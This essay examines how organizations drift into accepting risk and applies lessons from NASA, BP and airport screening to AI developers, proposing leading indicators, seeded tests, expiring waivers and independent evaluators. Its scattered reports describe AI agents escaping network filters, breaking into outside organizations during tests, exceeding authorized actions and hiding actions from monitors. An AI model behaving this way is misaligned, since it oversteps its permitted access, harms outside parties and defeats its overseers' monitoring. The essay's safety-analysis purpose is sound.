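However, pausing after an accident is weaker evidence than it seems that a developer isn't normalizing risks. NASA grounded the shuttle after Challenger and still came to accept loose foam before Columbia. Normalization is about how people treat warnings while nothing terrible has happened, and by August OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company.

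The companies were also under pressure from their own staff. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if needed. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and both companies endorsed it within hours. Some in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. A popular commentator who posts as Roon called them a possible success for it, but added, "Next time let's do it proactively". If the letter contributed, the companies were responding partly to each other. The test assumes that competitors' moves push a company to be less careful, but a competitor's pause makes it easier to be careful.

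OpenAI's decisions in September are stronger evidence against normalization. On 20 September an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. In June its staff had let a test continue even though agents were moving through the company's internal network. If the September incident caused the pause, OpenAI reacted much more strongly than it had in June to what was probably a smaller event, whereas people getting used to an anomaly would be expected to react less. The Associated Press, however, linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer, which would be a more serious trigger.

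Later that month Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. This is the most informative of the decisions because OpenAI gave up a planned product over a test result, before any customer could use it.

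Two companies made these four decisions within about two months, all after the same wave of incidents. Because those incidents could have influenced all four, the decisions are closer to one observation than to four independent ones. We would learn more about OpenAI's standard from its response to a similar test result after a year with few incidents.

### Delegation at Google DeepMind

A company's engineering teams could also drift without any change in policy. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might happen at Google DeepMind. The company had argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers examined the argument for about a day a week over three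 months.

Part of their review describes how safeguards could weaken before a later model causes harm. In the organizational version, teams first use AI for low-risk work such as documentation and testing. When the model does well, they give it tasks that senior engineers used to perform, with progressively less oversight. Eventually it writes most of the new software or runs much of the AI research, and the staff no longer understand the result well enough to recognize a fault. This could happen even if the model is not scheming and is working honestly and as well as it can.

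This matters because Google DeepMind's safety case relies partly on human oversight. The company assumes that a model would need exceptional stealth to get past the people watching it, but the model would need much less if those people had stopped watching closely. The company expected its conclusion to hold for immediate successor models within four months. The reviewers object that it set no measurable conditions, such as a change in how staff use the model, that would invalidate the argument sooner.

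Barrett and colleagues judged this drift "highly plausible" in the absence of robust oversight, because organizations in other dangerous industries have drifted in the same way. They did not observe it directly, as they had little contact with Google DeepMind and no detailed account of which teams used the model or how anyone supervised it. They rated the plausibility of a misaligned model deliberately weakening the company's safeguards as only low to moderate. Both ratings came from group discussion, without numerical probabilities. Finding out whether Google's teams are drifting would require dated records of the tasks they delegated and how closely people reviewed the results.

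## Organizational signals of drift and how well they predict accidents

Dated records of what an AI system does and how closely people review its work would show whether a company's safeguards had loosened. Reading years of such records takes a long time, so safety specialists look for a few *leading indicators*, which are measurements that should change before an accident, while there is still time to act. A *lagging indicator*, such as the number of injuries, measures harm that has already happened. The cases described so far suggest twelve possible leading indicators of drift, which concern anomalies, checks, authority and information.

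### Twelve signals

Relabelling an anomaly so that it no longer requires investigation can be a sign of drift if the system has not changed. It is legitimate if somebody has investigated the event and found it harmless, so the record should include the reason. Other possible signs are that staff close reports without finding the cause, or that the same fault returns after a repair. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which BP set up after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, found that audits of BP's American refineries kept turning up the same problems. The panel took this as a sign that the company was not finding the true causes.

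A check can weaken because reviewers spend less time on each case, approve nearly everything, have more cases to read, or fall behind with scheduled tests. Most of these changes can have innocent explanations. Reviewers get faster with practice, and Kasneci and Kasneci point out that near-total approval may reflect either a strong model or a review that is only a formality. An overdue test is harder to excuse, because the organization set the date itself. But a late test no longer counts as overdue if managers lengthen the interval, as happened with the wear tests at Alaska Airlines, so the interval needs tracking as well.

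Signals about authority concern who can stop the system and what they have to prove first. Waiving a requirement once may be sensible, but if managers renew the waiver every quarter, the requirement no longer has any effect. The burden of proof has shifted if someone who asks for a delay must prove danger, as Thiokol's engineers had to before the Challenger launch. Another signal is that nobody can stop the system promptly. Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, asked employees of a chemical manufacturer whether operators had the power to shut equipment down when a safety device failed. A company with an AI agent could test this by asking whoever is on call at three in the morning to halt a copy of the agent.

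Staff may stop reporting what they see, or their warnings may never reach the people who could act on them. A fall in reports is especially ambiguous because it can also mean that there are fewer problems. At BP, warnings could disappear without anyone blocking them, because managers combined the refineries' results on the way up, and the formal reports to the refining division did not give separate figures for each refinery.

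| Group | Signal | How to measure it in an AI deployment | Case or study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies | Relabelled as expected | Kinds of event that no longer require investigation, though the system is unchanged | NASA's downgrading of loose foam before Columbia |
| Anomalies | Closed without a cause | Share of closed reports that name no cause | Weak investigations at BP (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel) |
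| Anomalies | Recurring | Share of repaired faults that return within 90 days | Challenger's O-rings |
| Checks | Shorter reviews | Median time per case, for cases of similar difficulty | Proposal by Kasneci and Kasneci |
| Checks | Near-total approval | Share of outputs that reviewers approve unchanged | Permission requests in Claude Code |
| Checks | More cases per reviewer | Cases waiting and cases completed per reviewer each day | Growing queues for reviews of AI-written code |
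| Checks | Overdue tests | Number past their date, and the interval between tests | Late equipment inspections at BP |
| Authority | Repeated waivers | Number renewed more than once, and the age of the oldest | The launch constraint on the shuttle |
| Authority | Critics must prove danger | Who had to supply the evidence in the last ten disputes over a delay | The Challenger teleconference |
| Authority | Nobody able to stop the system | Minutes the person on call needs to halt a test copy | Survey by Payne and colleagues |
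| Information | Fewer reports | Share of the anomalies in the agent's logs that somebody reported | Falling anomaly counts at NASA before both shuttle disasters |
| Information | Warnings that stop too low | Highest level each serious warning reached, and after how many days | OpenAI's message board |

People can improve many of these figures without improving safety. For example, a reviewer who knows that her manager tracks reading time can leave each case open without reading it.

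### Approval rates and seeded tests

Suppose reviewers at a company approve 99% of an agent's decisions in both January and June. The company also runs a *seeded test*, placing known errors among the real cases to measure how many the reviewers catch. They catch 45 of 50 in January, an estimated rate of 90% (95% interval about 79% to 96%), and 30 of 50 in June, an estimated rate of 60% (about 46% to 72%). Chance is an unlikely explanation for a drop that large, but a manager who looked only at the approval rate would probably conclude that nothing had changed.

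The approval rate can stay level while the agent gets worse if reviewers also catch a smaller share of its errors. If reviewers reject only wrong decisions, the share of decisions they reject is the agent's error rate multiplied by *d*, the share of errors they catch. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 decisions a month, not counting the planted ones. In January it gets 111 wrong, and the reviewers catch 100 and miss 11. In June it gets 167 wrong, and the reviewers again catch 100. They approve 99% of decisions in both months, but in June they miss 67 errors, about six times as many as in January.

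Even if the agent had not become worse, the approval rate would hardly have moved. The reviewers would have caught 67 of 111 errors in June and approved 99.3% of decisions, which the manager's weekly summary might round to 99%. They would have missed 44 errors, four times as many as in January. With the seeded test, the manager can also estimate how many errors the agent made by dividing the number of rejections by *d*. In the first version of June, this gives 100 / 0.6, or about 167 errors.

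A small seeded test is not much use. If the company had planted only ten errors each time and the reviewers had caught nine and then six, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, and someone has to remove them before the agent acts on them. Planting them raises the total number of errors, in this case from 111 to 161 in January. People find common targets more easily than rare ones, so the test may slightly overstate how well the reviewers do. It also covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, so a team could score well on duplicate payments and still miss a new kind of fraud.

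Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command was a seeded test of this kind. It revealed a weakness that no one could have identified from Claude Code's high approval rate alone.

### Good injury figures at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit when a distillation tower overfilled with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through relief valves into a drum with an open stack, shot out of the top and exploded. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, all 15 people who died were in or around contractors' trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the unit.

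BP had judged the danger of such an event mainly by its injury rates. Safety engineers distinguish *personal safety*, which concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, from *process safety*, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. BP had worked hard on personal safety, and its injury rates had improved significantly. The BP panel concluded that the company had mistaken this improvement for a sign that process safety was acceptable too. Injury rates can improve while process safety gets worse, because measures that prevent falls, such as handrails, don't stop a tower from overfilling.

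The panel found serious weaknesses at all five of BP's American refineries, including overdue inspections and equipment tests and a reporting system that probably failed to capture many near misses. It did not measure whether process safety was declining, and its charter barred it from duplicating the official investigation into the causes of the explosion. The CSB adds that budget cuts had affected training courses, fire drills and safety meetings at Texas City, and that the refinery had not reviewed how the cuts affected safety.

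BP did have better figures. Between 2001 and 2003 it increased its monitoring of overdue inspections and leaks, but the panel thought the company had apparently not understood or accepted what the data showed. The panel left open whether executives never received the warnings about individual refineries or received them and did not respond effectively. But EHS Today's *CSB* quotes Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, as saying that executives in London, including at least one member of the executive board, had received critical audits and studies, and that BP's response was "too little and too late". She also said that executives challenged the refineries in 2004 to cut their budgets by another 25%. If she is right, structural secrecy explains only part of the failure, because at least some warnings reached people with the power to act.

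OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, also concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates. According to the Chemical Safety Board's final report, as quoted by EHS Today, it paid less attention to rare catastrophes as a result. A refinery with a low injury rate could therefore seem safe to its owner and get less attention from OSHA, even if its risk of a catastrophe was high.

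The board recommended better indicators, and in April 2010 the industry published a standard that sorts process safety measurements into four tiers, two suitable for public reporting and two for use within a facility. That same month, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. Insurance Journal (2012) reports that the board's investigators again criticized companies for concentrating on injury rates and thought timely checks of safety-critical equipment would be a better measure. This recommendation is plausible, but it came from investigations of disasters, not from a comparison of rigs that exploded with rigs that did not.

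BP mistakenly took falling personal injury rates as a sign that its refineries were controlling the risk of major accidents. An AI company could make the same mistake by judging an agent's safety from customer complaints or accuracy on routine tasks. Wrong answers may become rarer while the agent collects permissions that nobody has reviewed.

### Evidence that signals predict accidents

Much of the statistical evidence concerns *safety climate*, how employees perceive their organization's safety policies, procedures and practices. Researchers measure it with questionnaires. *How it safety climate formed* (He, 2019) calls it "a robust predictor of safety outcomes" and cites several *meta-analyses*, which pool the results of many studies. One of these meta-analyses, *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010), gives much weaker support than that phrase suggests.

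Many studies of safety climate compare a survey with injuries that have already happened. This is a poor test of prediction, because people who have seen a colleague hurt may give their employer a lower score. Beus and colleagues therefore analysed studies separately depending on whether the survey or the injuries came first. When the survey came first, the correlation between a group's climate and its later injuries was −0.24. If both measurements follow a bell curve, about 58% of groups with a below-average climate would later have above-average injuries, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

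When the injuries preceded a group's rating of its own safety, the correlation was −0.29. These ratings thus correlated with past injuries at least as strongly as with future ones. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke found a stronger correlation with later injuries (−0.33) than with earlier ones (−0.22), but it mixed individuals' ratings with those of whole groups.

Results also differed widely between workplaces. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation between climate and later injuries could be anywhere from −0.65, which would make climate a useful warning, to +0.18, which would mean slightly more injuries where the climate was better. The relation weakened the longer researchers counted injuries after a survey. They counted for nine or ten months on average, but drift can take years, so a good score from two years ago is little reassurance.

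Employees' belief that management was committed to safety predicted later injuries better than overall safety climate did. Employees who held this belief had fewer injuries, with a correlation of −0.30 and an estimated range of −0.41 to −0.18. The relation is still modest, but it seems to hold in most workplaces. Beus and colleagues also report that Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, found injuries to be more closely related to a group's shared view than to individuals' views. A manager who uses climate as a signal should therefore survey the whole team, although a lone dissenter can be right, as Boisjoly was about the O-rings.

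None of this shows that safety climate predicts disasters. Beus and colleagues found a correlation of −0.08 between safety climate surveys and later injuries that needed more than first aid, but it came from only two results and is too uncertain to mean much. Injury records are also unreliable. A US government audit suggested that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or losing a reward. A site where people are afraid to speak could therefore have a very poor safety climate but few recorded injuries, and studies that use such records would underestimate the relation between climate and injuries.

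Payne and colleagues studied accidents more like the one at Texas City. In a 2007 survey, 7,728 employees at 62 sites of a multinational manufacturer that handled hazardous chemicals answered twelve questions about process safety. The researchers compared each site's answers with its spills, fires and property damage in the year before the survey and the year after. Sites whose employees reported better housekeeping had fewer minor fires the next year (a correlation of −0.44) and fewer moderately serious spills (−0.42). Sites whose employees said safety problems were promptly corrected also had fewer of both (−0.34 and −0.29).

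The questions closest to the theories of drift predicted incidents less well. Employees rated how well their site prevented large backlogs, improper bypassing of safeguards and tolerance of repeat audit findings, but their ratings did not significantly predict any type of incident. Neither did their answers about operators' power to shut equipment down.

The positive results also need some caution. Of the study's 144 correlations between answers and later incidents, five were statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about seven on average. All five came from the questions on housekeeping and prompt correction, and three were also significant at the 1% level, so they are probably not pure luck. But the answers to both questions were also related to the previous year's incidents. A site with many fires one year may simply have many the next, which a manager could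 predict from the fire records without a survey.

The failure to find a relation for the other questions is equally inconclusive. With only 62 sites, a study will detect a true correlation of −0.2 about a third of the time. Differences were also harder to find because the company had a strong safety record and its sites gave fairly similar answers. The worst incidents, such as those with more than $150,000 of property damage, were too rare to analyse at all, a problem for any study of disasters. If 2% of sites have a major accident each year, 62 sites will have about one a year, which is too few to show which of twelve questions predict such accidents.

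For AI deployments, Kasneci and Kasneci propose measuring, among other things, review time, the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, and how often people override the system. They do not test whether any of these measurements predicts accidents. *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, a study of code reviewers' comments, tried to predict rising approval rates, which are themselves only a signal of drift.

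A large company could test some of the signals without waiting for accidents. It could record review times, caseloads and approval rates for 100 teams in January, then give every team the same test containing planted errors in June. If the teams with the shortest reviews caught as many errors as the others, review time would be a poor signal in that company. The study would not show how often missed errors lead to accidents.

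### Hindsight and the choice of failed cases

Another objection to drift theories is that investigators usually find drift after an accident, when they know the outcome, and that they examine an organization because it failed. Better statistics on existing cases would not remove this objection.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that knowing an outcome strongly affects people's judgment. He gave people a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory about a one-in-three chance on average. Those told that the British had won put it at more than one in two, and those told of a different result raised their estimate for that result instead. When he asked others to answer as if they did not know the result, they could not fully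 set it aside. Knowing the result also changed which details people considered relevant.

An investigator reading an accident file is in much the same position, as is anyone reading about OpenAI's June alert today. Dated documents offer some protection because memory can't change them. They show, for example, that NASA downgraded the foam problem before Columbia broke up. But hindsight still influences which documents an investigator selects. A fairer test would mix files from organizations that had accidents with files from others that did not, remove every mention of the outcome, and ask experts to identify which organizations had accidents.

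Studying only failed cases would be a problem even for an investigator with perfect judgment. Finding that every company that suffered a disaster had repeatedly renewed its waivers would mean little if every other company had done the same. US Airways, for instance, greased its jets about as rarely as Alaska Airlines and found no excessive wear.

The BP panel allows a small comparison because it examined all five of BP's American refineries, not just the one that had exploded. It found tolerance of serious deviations from safe practice and apparent complacency about serious risks at every refinery, so BP could not have used those signals to work out which one was in the most danger. Openness varied more. The panel saw trust and good communication at Cherry Point and, for the most part, at Carson, but not at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. Toledo had a fatal fire in 2022, but this is weak evidence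 that the signal predicts accidents, because the fire came fifteen years after the panel's report and many refineries will have an accident given enough time. The panel's members also knew about the Texas City explosion when they visited the refineries.

### What a signal can justify

A calculation shows how a signal can be common before accidents and still be a poor forecast. Suppose that 2% of organizations will have a serious accident in the coming year. A signal, such as repeated waivers, is present in 80% of them and in 40% of the rest. Among 1,000 organizations, 20 will have an accident, and 16 of those show the signal. Of the 980 others, 392 show it too. The risk for an organization with the signal is therefore 16 in 408:

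(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.98) ≈ 3.9%

Only about 4% of organizations with repeated waivers have an accident, although a researcher who studied only the 20 accidents would find repeated waivers in 16 of them and might consider the signal very reliable. The signal is still useful for deciding which organizations to examine first, because the risk without it is only 0.7% (4 in 592).

These percentages are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 40%. If 70% of organizations without an accident also showed the signal, an organization with the signal would have a 2.3% risk of an accident, hardly more than the average. Studies of disasters can help researchers estimate how often failed organizations show a signal, but estimating how often healthy ones do requires studying them too.

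Three independent signals of the same strength would be more informative than one, and would raise the estimated risk to about 14%. In practice, though, a single staff shortage can shorten reviews, push up approval rates and delay tests. The three signals together would then give the manager little more evidence than any one of them.

A risk of 3.9% can be enough to justify an inquiry. Suppose an accident costs $10 million, an inquiry costs $20,000, and inquiries prevent a quarter of accidents. Investigating all 408 organizations with the signal would cost about $8 million and prevent four of their 16 accidents, saving $40 million. Shutting down all 408 systems for a month, at $500,000 each, would cost $204 million, more than the $160 million cost of all 16 accidents. A response as expensive as a shutdown therefore needs stronger evidence, which an inquiry might provide.

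Some signals also deserve attention whether or not they predict accidents. A smoke alarm with no battery doesn't make a fire more likely, but anyone who notices the battery is missing should replace it. Reviewers who miss 20 of 50 planted errors are probably missing real ones too, and the company has reason to find out why even if its chance of a disaster this year is tiny.

The refund company's managers could not have used the accounting code for double payments to forecast a large loss, but it was reason enough to have clerks re-examine 2,000 recent payments. At $2 each, the reviews would have cost $4,000.

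## Measures that halt or reverse drift

Re-examining 2,000 payments would show the refund company how much it was losing, but the finance manager could still raise the limit again next summer. The company also needs measures that keep working even when nobody feels any need for them. The evidence for such measures is uneven. Researchers have run experiments on seeded tests, for example, while the case for an independent authority rests largely on what happened at NASA.

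### Waivers that expire

Waivers with no end date, like old permissions, tend to stay in force because nobody gets around to withdrawing them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) counted 3,233 waivers for shuttle parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. More than 36% of them had gone ten years without a review. If a waiver has an expiry date, the original requirement comes back even when nobody acts, and whoever wants the exception has to argue for it again.

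Expiry dates on waivers would not have been enough for Challenger's seals, because Mulloy waived the launch constraint flight by flight. Whoever reviews a renewal therefore has to compare current practice with the original requirement, not with the previous waiver. After two renewals, someone else should decide whether to renew the waiver again. A committee with 200 waivers expiring on the same day will probably renew them in a batch, so the expiry dates should be spread over the year.

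Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a freeze of about a month in April, during which the company flagged faults in more than 10% of its environments, the artificial tasks in which its models practise during training. Every repaired environment had to pass a new review before returning to training. But some human reviewers wrongly dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

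### Rules fixed in advance

A rule written before the results come in makes it harder to justify the next relaxation by citing a quiet period. Factories that switch between normal and reduced inspection already use such rules. Barkett and colleagues want AI developers to release models in stages and require positive evidence of safety at each one. They argue that a developer who proceeds with a release unless somebody proves it dangerous recreates the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced.

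OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind in August 2026. When its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had covered the alert of 27 June, the on-call staff would have had to pause the evaluation, because they had already traced the alert to real activity by agents.

The rule could weaken without anyone changing its wording. If 49 of every 50 severe alerts are false, a responder who dismisses them all will be right 98% of the time, and her colleagues may mistake this for good judgment. OpenAI could test for this by occasionally planting a realistic alert and recording whether the responders pause the run.

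### Seeded tests in airport screening

Airports have long used seeded tests on baggage screeners. *Threat image projection* software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat, and the machine shows her whether she found the inserted picture, missed it or reported something else.

Experiments suggest that this could help because people miss rare targets mainly by demanding stronger evidence before they report one, and much less by losing the ability to see it. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe and colleagues (2013) tested 125 new American screeners. In the first three rounds, at most 5% of the simulated bags contained a threat and the screeners received no feedback. In the fourth round, half the bags did, and the screeners learned at once whether they were right.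 When threats became rare again in the last round, the screeners found more of them than in the first three.

The improvement may be partly due to practice, and the screeners were probably concentrating harder because they were taking their final evaluation. The experiment also doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. Still, it suggests that people who review an AI system's work should sometimes practise on a short batch in which half the cases are wrong, in addition to seeing occasional planted errors during the day.

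*Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends combining a large amount of data before judging a screener. It also recommends using a large collection of images that represents the real threats, because screeners can learn to recognize the fakes in a small one. People can also undermine a test on purpose. The US Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that staff at San Francisco's airport had followed undercover testers on security cameras in 2003 and 2004 and warned the screeners.

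A good score also covers only the part of the system tested. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried banned items past American airport security in 67 of 70 attempts, although screeners regularly saw projected images. Some of those items were on the testers' bodies, so the result does not show that the images failed to help screeners find banned items in bags.

Automated checks also need to be tested with inputs they should catch. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons were not running on these chats from May 2025 to April 2026. If Anthropic had tested every route each week with a request the filters were known to block, it would probably have found the gap within days instead of eleven months. OpenAI is adding automated programs that regularly test whether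 its security controls work.

### Independent authority to stop

Managers under production pressure will find it hard to stop their own project. After Challenger, the Presidential Commission recommended an independent safety office at NASA, and the agency created one. Seventeen years later, the Columbia board found that the office had no direct authority over the shuttle program's safety staff, who still depended for their funding on the programs they were supposed to check.

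The board therefore recommended a separate technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority could grant waivers to technical standards, and it would decide what counted as an anomaly. The shuttle program could not then have downgraded the loose foam on its own.

NASA gave this authority to its chief engineer in 2005, and he appointed senior engineers to exercise it over particular systems. By 2007 the agency was instead assigning it through the directors of its field centres. This change kept a separate route for technical objections but moved the authority closer to the organizations that did the work.

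In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might break off its tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, and that more delay would add to the schedule pressure in the program's last years. The two officials accepted that the crew would have a refuge and did not appeal. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

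The shuttle's safe return doesn't prove Griffin right, but the objection and the reasons for it reached the head of the agency, which had not happened before the Challenger launch in 1986. NASA had given dissenters a reliable way to be heard but not a veto, and schedule was still one of the arguments that outweighed their objection.

### Protected reporting

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn other airlines' pilots.

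The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, was designed to carry such warnings. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which does not regulate them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though crimes and accidents are excluded. People have filed more than two million reports. It is hard to say how many accidents the system has prevented, because aviation also became safer for many other reasons. The number of reports also doesn't measure how common a problem is, since people choose what to report.

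AI developers have no comparable system for sharing warnings, although Barkett and colleagues recommend one. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office, Anthropic began to review its test transcripts on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The review uncovered break-ins by Anthropic's own models that had gone unnoticed since April. OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet in May. If a shared system had passed on that warning, Anthropic might have begun its review two months earlier.

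Protecting people who report problems matters as much as giving them a channel for reporting. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the intrusion. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they say the company punished them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers, and they warn of a chilling effect on colleagues. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. Nobody outside the company can yet tell who is right, and the remaining staff can't easily tell either, so the dispute could discourage reports whichever side is right. A rule like the FAA's, which states in advance what is and isn't protected, would reduce this doubt.

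### What OpenAI and Anthropic carried out

OpenAI published its main remedies on 26 August 2026, and Anthropic published its own on 31 August. In September, both promised to admit outside evaluators. The table relies mostly on the companies' own descriptions, and the entries on their internal measures date from August.

| Measure | In place | Still unfinished or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Wider monitoring at OpenAI | Monitors must cover training and tests with tools for its stronger models | Covering every use of a model with tools |
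| Faster escalation at OpenAI | Severe alerts reach staff day and night, with the 30-minute rule | Stopping a test automatically when nobody answers |
| Central incident response at OpenAI | A general plan existed before the intrusion | Severity levels, and who may stop or restart a run |
| Staff moved to security at Anthropic | Most teams had met their goals by early summer | None stated |
| Safer tests at Anthropic | Software blocks attempts to escape, and tests have resumed | Some high-risk training environments remain closed |
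| Outside evaluators at Anthropic | METR began work in October | Published risk assessments |
| Outside evaluators at OpenAI | Agreements with four groups in November | Published reports, and access like an employee's |

OpenAI's technical report distinguishes fairly clearly between finished and unfinished work. The company "has expanded" its monitoring, but it "is developing" the tools to halt whole groups of tests and "will" define which teams must respond to an incident. The two unfinished measures matter most for a case like the alert of 27 June.

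In an effort that began in April, before the July incidents, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work. The company gave up this product work before any public embarrassment, which counts against the idea that it had simply grown used to the risk. But Anthropic concedes that the effort did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, and its models broke into real organizations during such evaluations.

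Anthropic also says its audits before release had given no sign of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests for such misbehaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that a model cannot solve without breaking the rules.

The best outside evidence on OpenAI's monitoring concerns an earlier version of the system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July. Among other flaws, they found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has repaired the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this when they published a summary in October.

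### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could counter both production pressure and structural secrecy, since they don't depend on a launch and can tell the public what they find. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-level access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. Another evaluator, SecureBio, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

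OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a narrower arrangement with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited its work.

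Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security or commercial reasons and choose which staff Apollo speaks to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but concludes that the agreements fall short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September. His conclusion is correct on the published terms. The agreements may still be expanded to meet Altman's pledge, but OpenAI has given no date for this.

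### When the protectors drift

Dekker warns that bodies meant to ensure safety take part in drift, as the FAA did when it approved each longer maintenance interval at Alaska Airlines. An evaluator inside an AI company faces similar pressures. It needs the company's cooperation, gets to know the staff, and may come to judge each new model against the previous one.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is already too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR is too small and that Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time. The last point is the most serious, because an evaluator that can lose its access has a reason to avoid conflict with the developer. METR's right to dispute redactions in public helps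 only while it still has access. Barkett and colleagues propose evaluators who don't need the developer's permission or depend on its money, which neither company's arrangement provides. Changing the evaluators every few years would also help, provided that each new team starts from the original safety commitments and not from its predecessor's last report.

Another objection applies to nearly every measure described here. If Snook is right, the stricter rules that follow a failure eventually widen the gap between procedure and practice. Barkett and colleagues also doubt that new rules alone will help. A reviewer who has to fill in a five-minute form for each of 80 cases a day will spend more than six and a half hours on forms. She will soon start copying the previous day's answers, which will leave the company with a false record as well as a weak check.

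The objection is much stronger against rules that add work than against changes to defaults. A waiver that expires automatically, or a payment limit built into software, doesn't depend on an employee remembering it. People can still switch such limits off, but they have to decide to do so, and that leaves a record. For rules that require effort, an organization can check whether staff could follow all of them and still finish a normal day's work. If not, it should remove a rule before adding another.

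### Five measures for the refund company

At launch, each of the refund company's reviewers read about 67 decisions a day. A random sample of one in ten would now come to 80 decisions a day, so the company would need a second reviewer. It could then adopt the following plan.

| Measure | Owner | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring limit | Finance manager | End of each quarter | The limit returns to $50 unless he justifies a higher one against the launch rules |
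| Rule for restoring checks | Support manager | Six wrong payments in a week's sample of 400 | The limit returns to $50 the same day |
| Seeded test | A clerk outside the support team | Reviewers catch fewer than 40 of 50 planted errors in a quarter | They practise with feedback and repeat the test |
| Authority to stop | An auditor who reports to neither manager | More than five refunds to one card in a day | The software stops the agent, and only the auditor can restart it |
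| Protected reporting | An outside accountant | Any report from staff | Both managers receive it without a name and answer in writing within ten working days |

The limit falls to $50 because the company could not bring back full review at short notice. Reading all 800 decisions would take twelve people. A promise to restore a check is hard to keep if the staff who performed it have left, but software can lower a limit in a minute. Larger claims would go back to human clerks, and the longer wait for customers would give managers a reason to find the fault quickly.

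The trigger of six errors avoids most false alarms. If the agent still gets one decision in 200 wrong, the weekly sample contains two errors on average and will contain six or more by chance about once in 60 weeks. If the error rate triples, the sample contains at least six errors in about 55% of weeks, which gives the company a 91% chance of noticing within three weeks. These figures assume that the reviewers recognize every error. If they recognize only 60%, the chance of counting six or more in any one week falls from 55% to about 16%.

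The seeded test guards against that weakness. Reviewers who catch 90% of errors would score below 40 out of 50 only about once in a hundred tests, while those who catch 60% would almost always score below 40. The clerk should write new errors each quarter and not tell the support manager when they will appear.

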